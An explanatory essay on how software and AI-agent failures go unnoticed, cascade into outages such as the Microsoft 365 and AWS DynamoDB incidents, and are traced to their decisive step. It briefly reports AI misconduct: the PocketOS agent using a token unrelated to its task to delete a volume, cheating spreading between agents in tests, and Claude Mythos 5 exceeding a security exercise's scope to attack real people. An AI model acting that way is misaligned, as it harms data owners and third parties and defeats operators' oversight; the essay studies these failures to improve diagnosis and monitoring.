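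A company could instead have a second model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges treat a long, complex series of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent has only read data and changed nothing. False alarms are another problem. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor flags 90% of failed runs and 5% of good ones. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 failures and 495 successes, so 85% of its alarms are false. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first.

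### Rules for the data

Some rules about a company's data should hold whichever version of the software is running. In the shop, every payment should belong to an order, and a $10 gift card should reduce what the customer owes by exactly $10. A separate program can regularly check the stored data against these rules. Checking the gift-card rule would reveal the overcharge from the first wrong order, without any information about the change that caused it.

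Google runs programs that check Gmail's data for damage. Each has found real damage, and developers expect to learn of most such faults within 24 hours. On Google Drive, a program checks that files match the folder listings and repairs some mismatches itself. In 2013, this program turned a potential emergency over disappearing files into a routine repair.

Gmail's data checks use a significant part of its computing capacity. The largest needs so much that it takes 10 to 14 days to get through all its data. The rules also need maintenance. If they are too strict, they block legitimate changes and engineers stop using them, and if they are too loose, they let damage through. Google therefore advises checking only for violations that would be devastating to users, which would probably exclude a one-dollar overcharge.

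A rule for checking stored orders can contain the same mistake as the software that created them. Suppose delivery should be free only on baskets that reach $50 after vouchers. If an agent writes both the software and the rule to use the total before vouchers, the stored orders will satisfy the rule.

### Comparing with an independent record

An independent record can reveal wrong values that look normal. The payment company's statement isn't independent, because it shows the same $81 that the shop requested, so it wouldn't expose the gift-card fault. The shop could instead price 10,000 recent orders with both the old and new versions of the pricing code and list every difference. Finance asked for a change only to members' orders with vouchers, so a gift-card order on the list would reveal the fault. One such order would be enough, whereas a comparison of error rates might take millions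 of requests.

Google describes a live form of this, in which a company sends a copy of real traffic to the new version and compares its replies, which users never see, with the ones users received. This takes more work to set up than an ordinary canary. The two versions can also affect each other if they share stored data, and the company has to make sure the copied traffic doesn't charge anyone's card a second time.

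Someone also has to separate the intended differences from the mistakes. If the voucher change alters 400 prices correctly and two wrongly, the two are easy to overlook. The comparison can't check a new feature, such as the delivery rule, because the old version has no output to compare. It also misses any error that both versions share.

### Breaking the system on purpose

Any of these checks can fail silently. Of the 827 checks on Wu's assistant, 67 had been doing nothing for months. Their instructions were stored under a different label from the one the checking program read, so the program ran an empty instruction each time and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this when he deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and no alarm went off. He now tests every new check this way and then undoes the violation.

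The shop could do the same by releasing a version with a deliberate pricing error to a test copy of its system and checking whether anything stops it. Backups need a similar test. Google argues that a company knows it can recover its data only if it does so, and recommends continuous, automatic practice restores. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in 2011, its engineers had already rehearsed the recovery many times, and they restored more than 99% of the data sooner than they had estimated.

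Testing monitoring with deliberate faults takes engineers' time and requires a realistic copy of the system, or strict limits if the company runs the tests in production. The tests cover only the faults that someone thinks to plant, and a check that passes may later stop working. Wu staged 16 deliberate failures, six of them chosen to probe suspected gaps. The first run exposed weaknesses, and he added checks until all 16 set off an alarm, which showed that the assistant could detect those failures but not that it would detect others.

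A test can also miss a fault because of when it is run. During the assistant's nine-hour outage, one program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and another reported a successful restart without checking that the service was working. The remaining alarms went through a filter that silenced the assistant at certain hours, even on the channel meant for emergencies. A deliberate outage outside those hours would have tested the other alarms but missed the fault in the filter.

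## Shared causes and cascades

A fault that gets past tests, reviewers and monitoring may do little harm on its own, but it can do far more if it is present in many places, if ordinary events combine to trigger it, or if the response to one failure causes another.

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a fault, a supplier or an assumption. Spare machines don't protect against this if they have the same faulty configuration. On 29 October 2025, an accidental configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that handles traffic to websites, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025). CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that a software defect let the faulty configuration through, and that Microsoft had to restore the last working one across its global fleet.

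A latent defect, such as the overly broad token at PocketOS, may cause harm only when several conditions occur together, each of them so ordinary that nobody treats it as a warning. In a cascade, the response to one failure overloads or disables another part of the system. For example, if one of the shop's two checkout servers stops, the other has to do all the work and may stop too.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

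Most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, couldn't reach their mailboxes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

The cause dated from July, when Microsoft installed a fix for an earlier problem on the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online. The fix spread worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on the company's preliminary report. But the fix contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load. Tasks on a server often take turns using a shared resource, and each task locks the resource while using it. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains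 that, with the defect, so many tasks competed for the same lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated problem from the previous day rather than to planned maintenance.

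A defect like this can stay hidden. As a made-up example, suppose maintenance reduces capacity on one day in 10, Teams traffic moves on one day in 20, and traffic peaks every day. If the first two are independent, they coincide on one day in 200. The defect then has a 61% chance of causing no trouble for 100 days. Watching the new version under full load for a month before wider release would catch it only about 14% of the time.

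### How the failure spread

When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system automatically sent that server's work to healthy ones. This normally keeps a service running, but here the extra load triggered the same defect in those servers. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

Suppose there are 100 servers, and the defect locks up any server that receives more than 100 requests a second. Ordinary peak traffic is 7,500 requests a second, and Teams adds 750.

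| Situation at peak | Servers running | Requests per server | Further failures the rest can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Reduced capacity only | 86 | 87 | 11 |
| Teams traffic only | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| Both | 86 | 96 | 3 |

When both conditions are present, a fourth failure leaves 82 servers with more than 100 requests a second each, and those soon fail too. If servers without the defect could each handle 150 requests a second, 31 of the 86 could fail without overloading the rest.

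Restarting servers didn't work for the same reason. If ten come back while the full load is waiting, each faces 825 requests a second and locks up again. Microsoft's usual rollback methods couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old, so engineers wrote an update to restore the earlier behaviour. They began installing it 15 hours after the outage started and brought servers back in batches.

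Two other protections failed to contain the damage. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into separate units so that a failure in one region doesn't spread, but a separate fault stopped this isolation from working. Microsoft Teams can also switch between two independent gateway systems, and about 15 hours before the outage it had switched to the one that carries email. This added load to a gateway that Exchange Online can't switch away from "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

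On 13 November Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft had not finished its review. In the same statement it attributed the problem to a network capacity upgrade, but in later reports it blamed the July fix. The changed explanation is a reason to treat the first statement with some caution, but it isn't evidence that agents were involved.

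If Microsoft's account is correct, a silent defect produced by conventional engineering passed load tests and a staged release and reached production worldwide. An agent's involvement in a future outage therefore won't show that agents made it more likely, unless there is a comparison with conventional engineering.

### The DynamoDB outage

Automation can also cause an outage even when no language model is involved. In October 2025, two copies of a simple program at AWS undid each other's work, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

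DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers and many of its own services rely on. Other programs find it through DNS, which translates a service's name into the numeric addresses of its servers. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically with two programs. The Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which servers should receive traffic, and the Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

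On the night of 19 October, one Enactor became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's address in northern Virginia, a second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted plans that were many versions out of date, including the one the slow Enactor had just applied. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the Enactors couldn't apply any further plans to repair the record, so people had to correct it by hand.

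Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. Each Enactor followed its rules. A check immediately before the overwrite, as well as at the start, would probably have prevented the failure.

AWS restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 hours more. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, tracks its physical servers through leases that it has to renew every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management system attempted so many renewals that they timed out before it could finish, which created still more renewals to attempt. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines.

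That recovery led to the next problem, because a backlog of network settings meant that new virtual machines started before they had working connections. AWS's health checks marked those machines as unhealthy and removed them, then restored them when a later check passed. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which then took more capacity out of service, including some that worked. The connection errors stopped only after engineers turned off the automatic removal.

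ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. The disruption also reached beyond Virginia. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because a defect made every region depend on a sign-in service in Virginia. Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but one of its subsystems returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate users.

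AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, a failure in one part quickly affects the next, leaving little time or slack for anyone to step in.

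On this view, adding safety devices can't remove the danger, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In the AWS outage, for example, the race couldn't have happened with a single Enactor, but if that Enactor had failed, all updates would have stopped. At Microsoft, the traffic system that protects users from a broken server spread the failure to the other servers.

The main criticism of Perrow's theory came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations are complex and tightly coupled, yet some have avoided catastrophe for long periods. The researchers credited habits such as treating small failures as warnings and letting the people with the most expertise decide in an emergency. The theory is also hard to test because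 it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so neither twenty safe years nor a single accident would show whether it is right.

Microsoft's outage partly supports both sides. Several ordinary conditions combined with a hidden fault, as Perrow would expect. But isolated servers had started failing in some regions after the Teams traffic moved, hours before the main outage. An organisation that investigated every small failure might have found the defect in time, although a company with so many servers constantly sees isolated failures.

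Companies can also make their systems less tightly coupled. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion gives people time to intervene, and a service can keep its remaining servers running by turning some users away when there is too much traffic. Delegating work to agents often removes this slack, because companies adopt them partly to avoid waiting for people. The good record of high-reliability organisations also depends on experienced staff who know what normal operation looks like, so it is weak evidence about how a company will do after replacing those staff with agents.

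### More changes at once

He and colleagues measured the increase in changes, but what it does to large outages is an inference.

Suppose a company introduces two latent defects a month, and each stays dormant for a year on average. Its production systems then contain about 24 dormant defects at any time. If the company makes changes twice as often and the share with latent defects stays the same, that number will eventually rise to about 48.

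Changes can also interfere with each other. Twenty changes released in the same week form 190 possible pairs, while 40 form 780. Most pairs are unrelated, but doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts.

Agents that operate live systems could also create triggering conditions more often, by restarting servers or moving traffic. If each of the two less common conditions in the Microsoft example became twice as frequent, they would coincide on one day in 50 instead of one in 200. Hidden defects would then cause trouble sooner, but the trouble might be easier to fix, because the faulty change would be more recent and engineers could still reverse it in the usual way.

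### One model at many companies

Experiments such as Mehta's have measured how often models repeat mistakes, but it is an inference that many companies will therefore ship the same fault. That inference may not hold, because companies' code and instructions differ, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a rare output.

A shared fault leads to a common-cause failure only if it also makes systems fail at the same time, which a particular date could do. Suppose 1,000 companies ask the same model for code that sets a subscription's renewal date one year ahead, and the code fails on 29 February because the next year has no such date. The fault would go unnoticed at all 1,000 companies for months or years, and then their renewals would fail on the same day.

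Such an outage would be harder to repair than Microsoft's. Microsoft could end its outage by fixing one set of servers, but each of the 1,000 companies would have to find and correct its own copy of the fault. If they also relied on the same model for repairs, they would be using the model that introduced the fault to fix it, and an outage at the model's supplier would leave them all without their usual repair tool at once.

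Thousands of companies already rely on the same cloud services and code libraries, so agents add a new shared cause of failure to several existing ones. Agents could also reduce the existing causes if companies use them to write small pieces of software for themselves instead of all depending on the same library.

### Agents that react to each other

The AWS outage shows that automated programs can together cause a failure even when each follows its own rules. Extending this to agents is an analogy, because the Enactors were simple programs with fixed rules. An agent might notice an empty address record and stop, or it might try a repair that nobody expected.

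Suppose the shop has one agent that cuts costs by switching off idle servers and another that adds servers when pages load slowly. After a quiet hour, the first switches off four servers. Customers return, pages slow down, and the second starts four more, which look idle until traffic reaches them. The first switches them off again. Each agent's log would show only sensible actions, and a person would have to read both logs to see the loop. Such loops already occur in systems without agents, and engineers control them with simple measures such as a minimum time between changes.

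In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread from agent to agent, which is some evidence that agents influence each other. But those agents were writing code for tests, so the result doesn't show how often agents disrupt each other on live systems.

### Fewer people who understand the system

He and colleagues also measured a fall in human review. With less review, fewer people are likely to know the code, so companies will probably recover from outages more slowly.

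Ending the AWS and Microsoft outages required people who knew how the parts of each system fitted together. AWS's automation couldn't repair the state it had created, and the engineers then faced a second failure for which nobody had written instructions. At Microsoft, it took about three hours after the first alert to establish that the load on each server was high because other servers had stopped, not because users were sending more traffic. Applying the wrong remedy at such a moment can prolong an outage.

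But Microsoft and AWS employ many such people and still took most of a day, so knowledge alone doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Measuring the effect of losing that knowledge would require comparing recovery times for similarly difficult outages at companies that have delegated different amounts of work to agents.

### From an outage to a catastrophe

Most software failures, like the deletion at PocketOS, harm one company and its customers. A failure at a major supplier reaches much further. The Microsoft outage affected 74 countries, according to Constantin. The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (2026) describes users ranging from banks and governments to county sheriffs and pharmacies.

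Family doctors, pharmacies and ambulance services in Britain reported problems (Lowden and Pye, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*, 2026). An official of the GMB union spoke of a "grave impact" on the health system but said that emergency responses appeared to be safe (CR Hoy, *Caída de Microsoft causa “grave impacto” en servicio de salud británico*, 2026).

Here, a catastrophe means thousands of deaths, or weeks without power, water or payments across a country. The November outage was far less severe, and comparing it with a catastrophe shows what else would have to go wrong for one to happen. The last column of the table is inference.

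| What a catastrophe would require | What happened in November 2026 | How agents could make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The fault stops services that keep people alive | Emergency responses appeared safe | Operators let agents control those services |
| The fallbacks fail too | Many health services asked patients to make contact without email | The same model maintains both the main system and the fallback |
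| The failure outlasts reserves such as generator fuel, or the damage is permanent | Service returned within about a day, and no email was lost | Fewer people can make repairs, or an agent deletes both data and backups |

A catastrophe requires the fallbacks to fail along with the main system, though it doesn't require every kind of damage at once. The chance of this depends heavily on whether the failures share a cause. Suppose there are two outages of this size a year, and one in 100 of them stops a life-critical service. If the fallback also fails in one in 20 of those cases, and one in 10 of these combined failures outlasts the reserves, a catastrophe happens about once in 10,000 years. If a shared cause raises each of the last two chances to one in two, it happens about once in 200 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them.

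The danger is worth taking seriously because real fallbacks have often shared a weakness with the systems they protected. The barriers between Microsoft's regions failed during an outage they were meant to contain, and AWS's support site locked customers out during an outage. In both cases, nobody discovered the weakness until the main system had failed. Agents could create similar weaknesses faster than people find them, and at many organisations at once. Silent damage is another concern, because a fault that slowly corrupts hospital or bank records, unlike an email outage, could go unnoticed until it has reached the backups.

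The argument against a catastrophic cascade is that many systems are still separate from one another. During the AWS outage, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. Lowden and Pye note that Northern Ireland's health service doesn't rely mainly on Microsoft. Power stations, water works and hospitals also have manual controls and physical safety devices that a software fault can't easily disable. Engineers ended both outages within about a day, and neither caused permanent loss on the scale of a catastrophe.

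The evidence supports a forecast of frequent and longer outages more than one of catastrophe. The outages would require only that current trends in code volume and human review continue and have the expected effects. A catastrophe would also require operators of essential services to give agents control over both their main systems and the fallbacks. Lorica's examples from banks and utilities, where agents work within tight limits, suggest that operators are not doing this so far.

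## Finding the step at which an agent went wrong

When an agent was involved in an outage or data loss, the natural place to look first for the cause is its trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, and the step that did the damage may have been a reasonable response to a much earlier mistake.

### What has to be on record

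*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says that each step of a trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result. This shows what the agent did, but often isn't enough to explain why. A company that wants to diagnose failures has to start keeping fuller records before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
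|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and its instructions | Whether the failures began with a change to either |
| Everything the model received before each step | Whether the agent lacked a fact or had it and didn't use it |
| Every tool call in full, with its result | Whether the agent sent a wrong command or a tool returned a wrong answer |
| The credential used for each call | What the agent had permission to do, and where it got that permission |
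| Files and data before and after | What changed, whatever the agent reported |

At PocketOS, for example, a record of credentials would have shown that the agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the agent's program replaces older steps with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. If the summary leaves out a warning from step 40, the agent no longer has that warning at step 200, even though the log still contains it. The company therefore has to keep each summary as the model received it.

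A long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any one failure. Commercial and open-source tools can store them in searchable form. But as Huo and colleagues note, companies usually keep these records separate from their tests, so engineers rarely turn a fault they find in a trajectory into an automatic check. Full records also contain customers' details and passwords, and need as much protection as production data.

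It can be hard to tell whether a set of records is complete. Anthropic's first search for break-ins left out some transcripts, and the company noticed this only when it was assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Why a rerun may not fail

An engineer can usually reproduce a failure in ordinary software by running the program again with the same input. An agent may act differently each time, because its model's output is partly random. A mistake made in one run out of 200 may well not appear in 100 reruns.

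By the time an engineer tries to reproduce a failure, other people may have edited the files, the supplier may have updated the model, and the failure itself may have destroyed the data that led to it. Some failures do recur reliably. An agent that misreads a request will probably misread it again, as in Mehta's experiment, but it may not repeat a rare destructive command.

An engineer can replay a run from a chosen step by giving the model the recorded results up to that point. This works until the model does something new, because the record has no result for a command the agent didn't send in the original run. From then on, the engineer needs a safe copy of the system or a simulator that produces realistic replies. Engineers can rarely repeat a run on the live system if its steps include deleting files or sending emails.

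### The earliest decisive error

Failure attribution means identifying the step in a failed trajectory that caused the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, define the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, add a test for whether an error is decisive. Leave all earlier steps as they were, correct the step in question, let the later steps adapt, and ask whether the task would now succeed. Combining the two gives the decisive step t*:

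t* = the smallest t for which step t is an error and correcting it would make the task succeed

Researchers then score a method's guess, g, in two ways:

Step accuracy = P(g = t*)

Agent accuracy = P(the agent that took step g also took step t*)

Suppose the online shop has four agents that work together to add a supplier's 300 products.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Plans to load the products, get their stock levels and produce a report |
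| 2 | Coder | Reads the first 20 rows, where every product code looks like an ordinary number |
| 3 | Coder | Stores the codes as numbers, which turns 00417 into 417 |
| 4 | Coder | Loads all 300 products without an error |
| 5 | Tester | Checks the first 20 products and finds them correct |
| 6 | Coder | Asks the warehouse for stock levels and gets "unknown code" for 12 products |
| 7 | Coder | Records those 12 products as having no stock |
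| 8 | Coder | Builds the product pages |
| 9 | Planner | Starts the report |
| 10 | Reporter | Divides each product's sales by its stock and crashes on a division by zero |

The crash happens at step 10, but the decisive error is at step 3. If the Coder had stored the codes as text, the warehouse would have recognised all 300 products and the report would have run. An engineer who read only the error message would probably make the report skip products with no stock. That would stop the crash but leave 12 products marked as sold out when they were still in the warehouse.

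A method that picked step 4 would identify the right agent but the wrong step. Identifying the agent is easier because the Coder took six of the ten steps, so a method that always named the agent with the most steps would be right here.

### Asking a model to find it

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trajectory and ask it which step was decisive. The model then has all the context at once, but it may give too much weight to certain positions in a long text.

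A second method shows the model one step at a time and asks whether that step contains the error. This keeps each question small, but every step adds another chance of a false alarm. If the search stops at the first "yes" and the model wrongly flags 5% of good steps, the search has only a 38% chance of reaching a decisive error at step 20.

Binary search means repeatedly splitting the trajectory in half and judging which half contains the error. A 29-step trajectory takes at most five judgments. But the search can't recover from a wrong judgment, so if each is right 80% of the time, all five are right only about a third of the time. The first judgment is also the hardest, because the half containing the crash usually looks worse, even when the error is in the other half.

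A single bad step can set off a series of error messages and failed retries, all of which are easier to notice than the step that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem downstream contamination.

Checking each step against rules gives the model a firmer basis for finding the error. AgentRx does this, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that verify constraints. For the shop, a model might first write the rule that every product code must match the supplier's file. Step 4 would break that rule, which leads directly back to step 3. The search depends on the quality of the rules, though, and a model that overlooks leading zeros won't write a rule about them.

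### Tracing errors back to their source

FALAT traces how steps depend on one another. It first describes how the task should have gone, using the request, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final result, but none of the steps in between. Rafi and colleagues leave those steps out because an agent's work can be consistent with its own early mistake. FALAT then compares the trajectory with this description, picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. FALAT can then drop steps that only passed an error on, and errors that a later step corrected. It keeps the three strongest candidates and assesses whether fixing each one would have produced the right result.

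*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairs to steps and estimates their effect without running anything. If a user has complained, it starts from the complaint, such as "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" It maps how the wrong value could have travelled through the trajectory to the complaint, then removes candidate steps from the map to look for a small set of repairs that would cut at least 80% of the connection. This suits runs that nobody can safely repeat, but the result depends on a language model's estimate of what a repair would have done.

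The method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues propose, SOAP, learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. It converts each step into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so SOAP gives a higher score, S, to steps that don't fit the common patterns. It then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they drew on:

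New score = S + γB

Here B is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each one drew on this step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a crash scores 0.9 and the original error 0.4, but the steps that drew on that error average 0.7. With γ at 1, the original error's score rises to 1.1, while the crash stays at 0.9 because nothing follows it. The score of an intermediate mistake, like recording zero stock in step 7, rises in a similar way, so SOAP can still pick a step after the original error. SOAP also needs some trajectories in which the decisive step is already marked, so that settings such as γ can be chosen.

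Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no marked steps for their score. They compare a model with an earlier version of itself from before its training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards:

Score = β × log(chance of the action in the trained model ÷ chance of it in the earlier version)

β is a positive constant. If the earlier version would take an action 40% of the time and the trained one 10%, the score is negative, which suggests that training discouraged such actions. Oh and colleagues report that this comes close to a method trained specifically for failure attribution. A company that rents its model usually can't use it, because few suppliers release the earlier version.

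### Scores on Who&When

Most of these methods have been tested on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed trajectories in which researchers marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm generated the agent systems that produced 126 of the trajectories, which average 9 steps. The other 58 came from systems built by people and average 29 steps. A random guess would find the decisive step about 11% of the time in a 9-step trajectory and 3% in a 29-step one.

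| Method and model | Step accuracy, shorter runs | Step accuracy, longer runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory at once, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | 22.2% | 4.6% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| CHIEF, an earlier method that maps causes | 37.3% | 17.0% | Rafi and colleagues |
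| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | Rafi and colleagues |
| SIRCA, Kimi K3 | 39.7% | 31.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Plain prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Plain prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |

The first three rows use the benchmark's original methods with a 2024 model. On the longer runs, binary search did little better than chance. The best scores are now several times higher, and the highest on the longer runs comes from just asking a strong model which step went wrong. It still picks the wrong step about three times in five.

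The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models and tested on different parts of the benchmark. For example, CHIEF scored 17.0% on the longer runs in Rafi and colleagues' test. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test, it scored 14.9% with GPT-4o and 3.5% with Qwen3.5-9B. The samples are also small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit a test of 28 longer runs, of which Opus 4.8 got 11 right, so its true accuracy could be from about 24% to 58%.

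Better models may not raise the scores much further. On the longer runs, Opus 5 gave one fewer correct answer than the older Opus 4.8. Jiang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy with SIRCA. However, none of these tests used the newest models.

A method that picks the step just before or after the decisive one can still save an engineer time. When Jiang and colleagues also counted those answers as correct, the older methods' accuracy rose by an average of 22 percentage points on the shorter runs and 7 on the longer ones.

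Some much higher scores come from artificial failures. RecordRoute, which learns from runs with the decisive step marked, found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs into which researchers had inserted an error, but in only 27.1% of 218 runs that had failed on their own. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, but those runs were also shorter, averaging about 6 entries compared with about 27, and RecordRoute had far more of them to learn from. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should still ask whether its advertised accuracy was measured on inserted errors or natural failures.

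### Long runs and coding runs

Coding agents often work for much longer than the agents in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains records of 1,140 long agent runs that failed, some of them from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2. Checking step by step found the exact step that caused the failure in 5.3% of cases. The benchmark's own method found it in 24.1% and came within five steps in 37.4%. Its guesses, including the exact ones, were off by about 39 steps on average. The method identified the responsible agent in 51.1% of cases.

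At that accuracy, a company can use a tool to choose where to look first, but can't rely on it to decide which instruction to rewrite or which agent to restrict, because three out of four such repairs would start from the wrong step.

*TrajAudit* (2026) describes RootSE, a benchmark for coding agents that also tests whether a diagnosis gives the right reason. The diagnosing model receives the task, the failed trajectory, the test code and the test's error messages. It has to name the earliest wrong step and justify its choice, and another model compares the justification with the correct one. The reason matters because an engineer told only that step 3 was wrong might change how the shop loads products without noticing the lost zeros.

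The error messages in RootSE help considerably, but a silent failure produces none. The engineer knows at most that some customers paid the wrong price, and may first have to find which of several thousand trajectories to examine.

### Whether there is always one decisive step

In the shop's trajectory, step 7 could also be the answer, because the Coder could still have saved the task there by investigating the 12 unknown codes, finding the missing zeros and restoring them. Under the rule of taking the earliest error, the answer is step 3, but someone could argue that the Coder was already wrong at step 2, when it judged a file of 300 rows by the first 20. Benchmarks record only one of these answers as correct, so some of the "errors" counted against a method may be defensible.

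Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the Coder had also read the supplier's prices as dollars when they were in euros. The task would then succeed only if both the codes and the prices were fixed. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the general problem as finding the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the task succeed. But they test FALAT on Who&When, which marks only one step per run.

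Jiang and colleagues collected 50 trajectories from agents that help operate telephone networks and marked one or more root causes in each. SIRCA found at least one root cause in 47% of the trajectories. On average it found 36% of a trajectory's root causes, and only about 20% of the steps it named were root causes.

The cause can also be something the agent never did. If an agent deletes a volume without checking what it contains, the missing check has no step number. SIRCA can return a missing action as a possible cause, but a method that only ranks recorded steps can at best pick a step near where the check should have been.

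Some causes lie outside the trajectory. An investigator who read only the PocketOS agent's steps would find the unchecked guess and the decision to delete, but not the token's excessive permissions or the lack of a delay on deletions. Those two problems existed long before the run and were easier to fix.

### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent what happened is quicker than any of these methods, and the answer often sounds convincing. In a well-known case, the PocketOS agent wrote a "confession" saying that it had guessed instead of checking. It wrote this after the deletion, when the founder, who had just lost his data, questioned it. A language model produces such an answer by continuing the conversation, so the answer may not describe what led to the earlier action. Asking why it broke the rules also prompts it to describe its actions as rule-breaking.

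An agent's explanation is still useful as a list of things to look up, because parts of it can be verified. For example, the trajectory would show whether the agent had checked the volume before deleting it. But engineers can't confirm from any log that it "guessed", because that is a claim about how the model arrived at its choice.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because it could at least have influenced the action, but it may leave out what mattered. Zheng and colleagues found that models' internal signals can contain information missing from their answers. In the longer runs, a small model, Qwen 7B, never found the decisive step, whether it judged each run as a whole or step by step. A simple program that read the same model's internal signals found the step in 29% of those runs, after training on examples with the step marked.

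### Replaying a run with different facts

An investigator can test an explanation by changing one fact and replaying the run. For PocketOS, the investigator could start a simulated copy of the run just before the deletion and add a note that the volume holds live data. If a mistake about the volume caused the deletion, the agent should no longer delete it. If the agent deletes the volume as often as before, the mistake doesn't explain what it did. Because runs vary, the investigator needs many replays both with and without the note.

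UK AISI did this on a large scale after the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff first noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, so the first sign came from outside the agents' own records. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

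Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. It examined the main transcript in depth and then the other eight. Anthropic and UK AISI shared their findings but published separately, and UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

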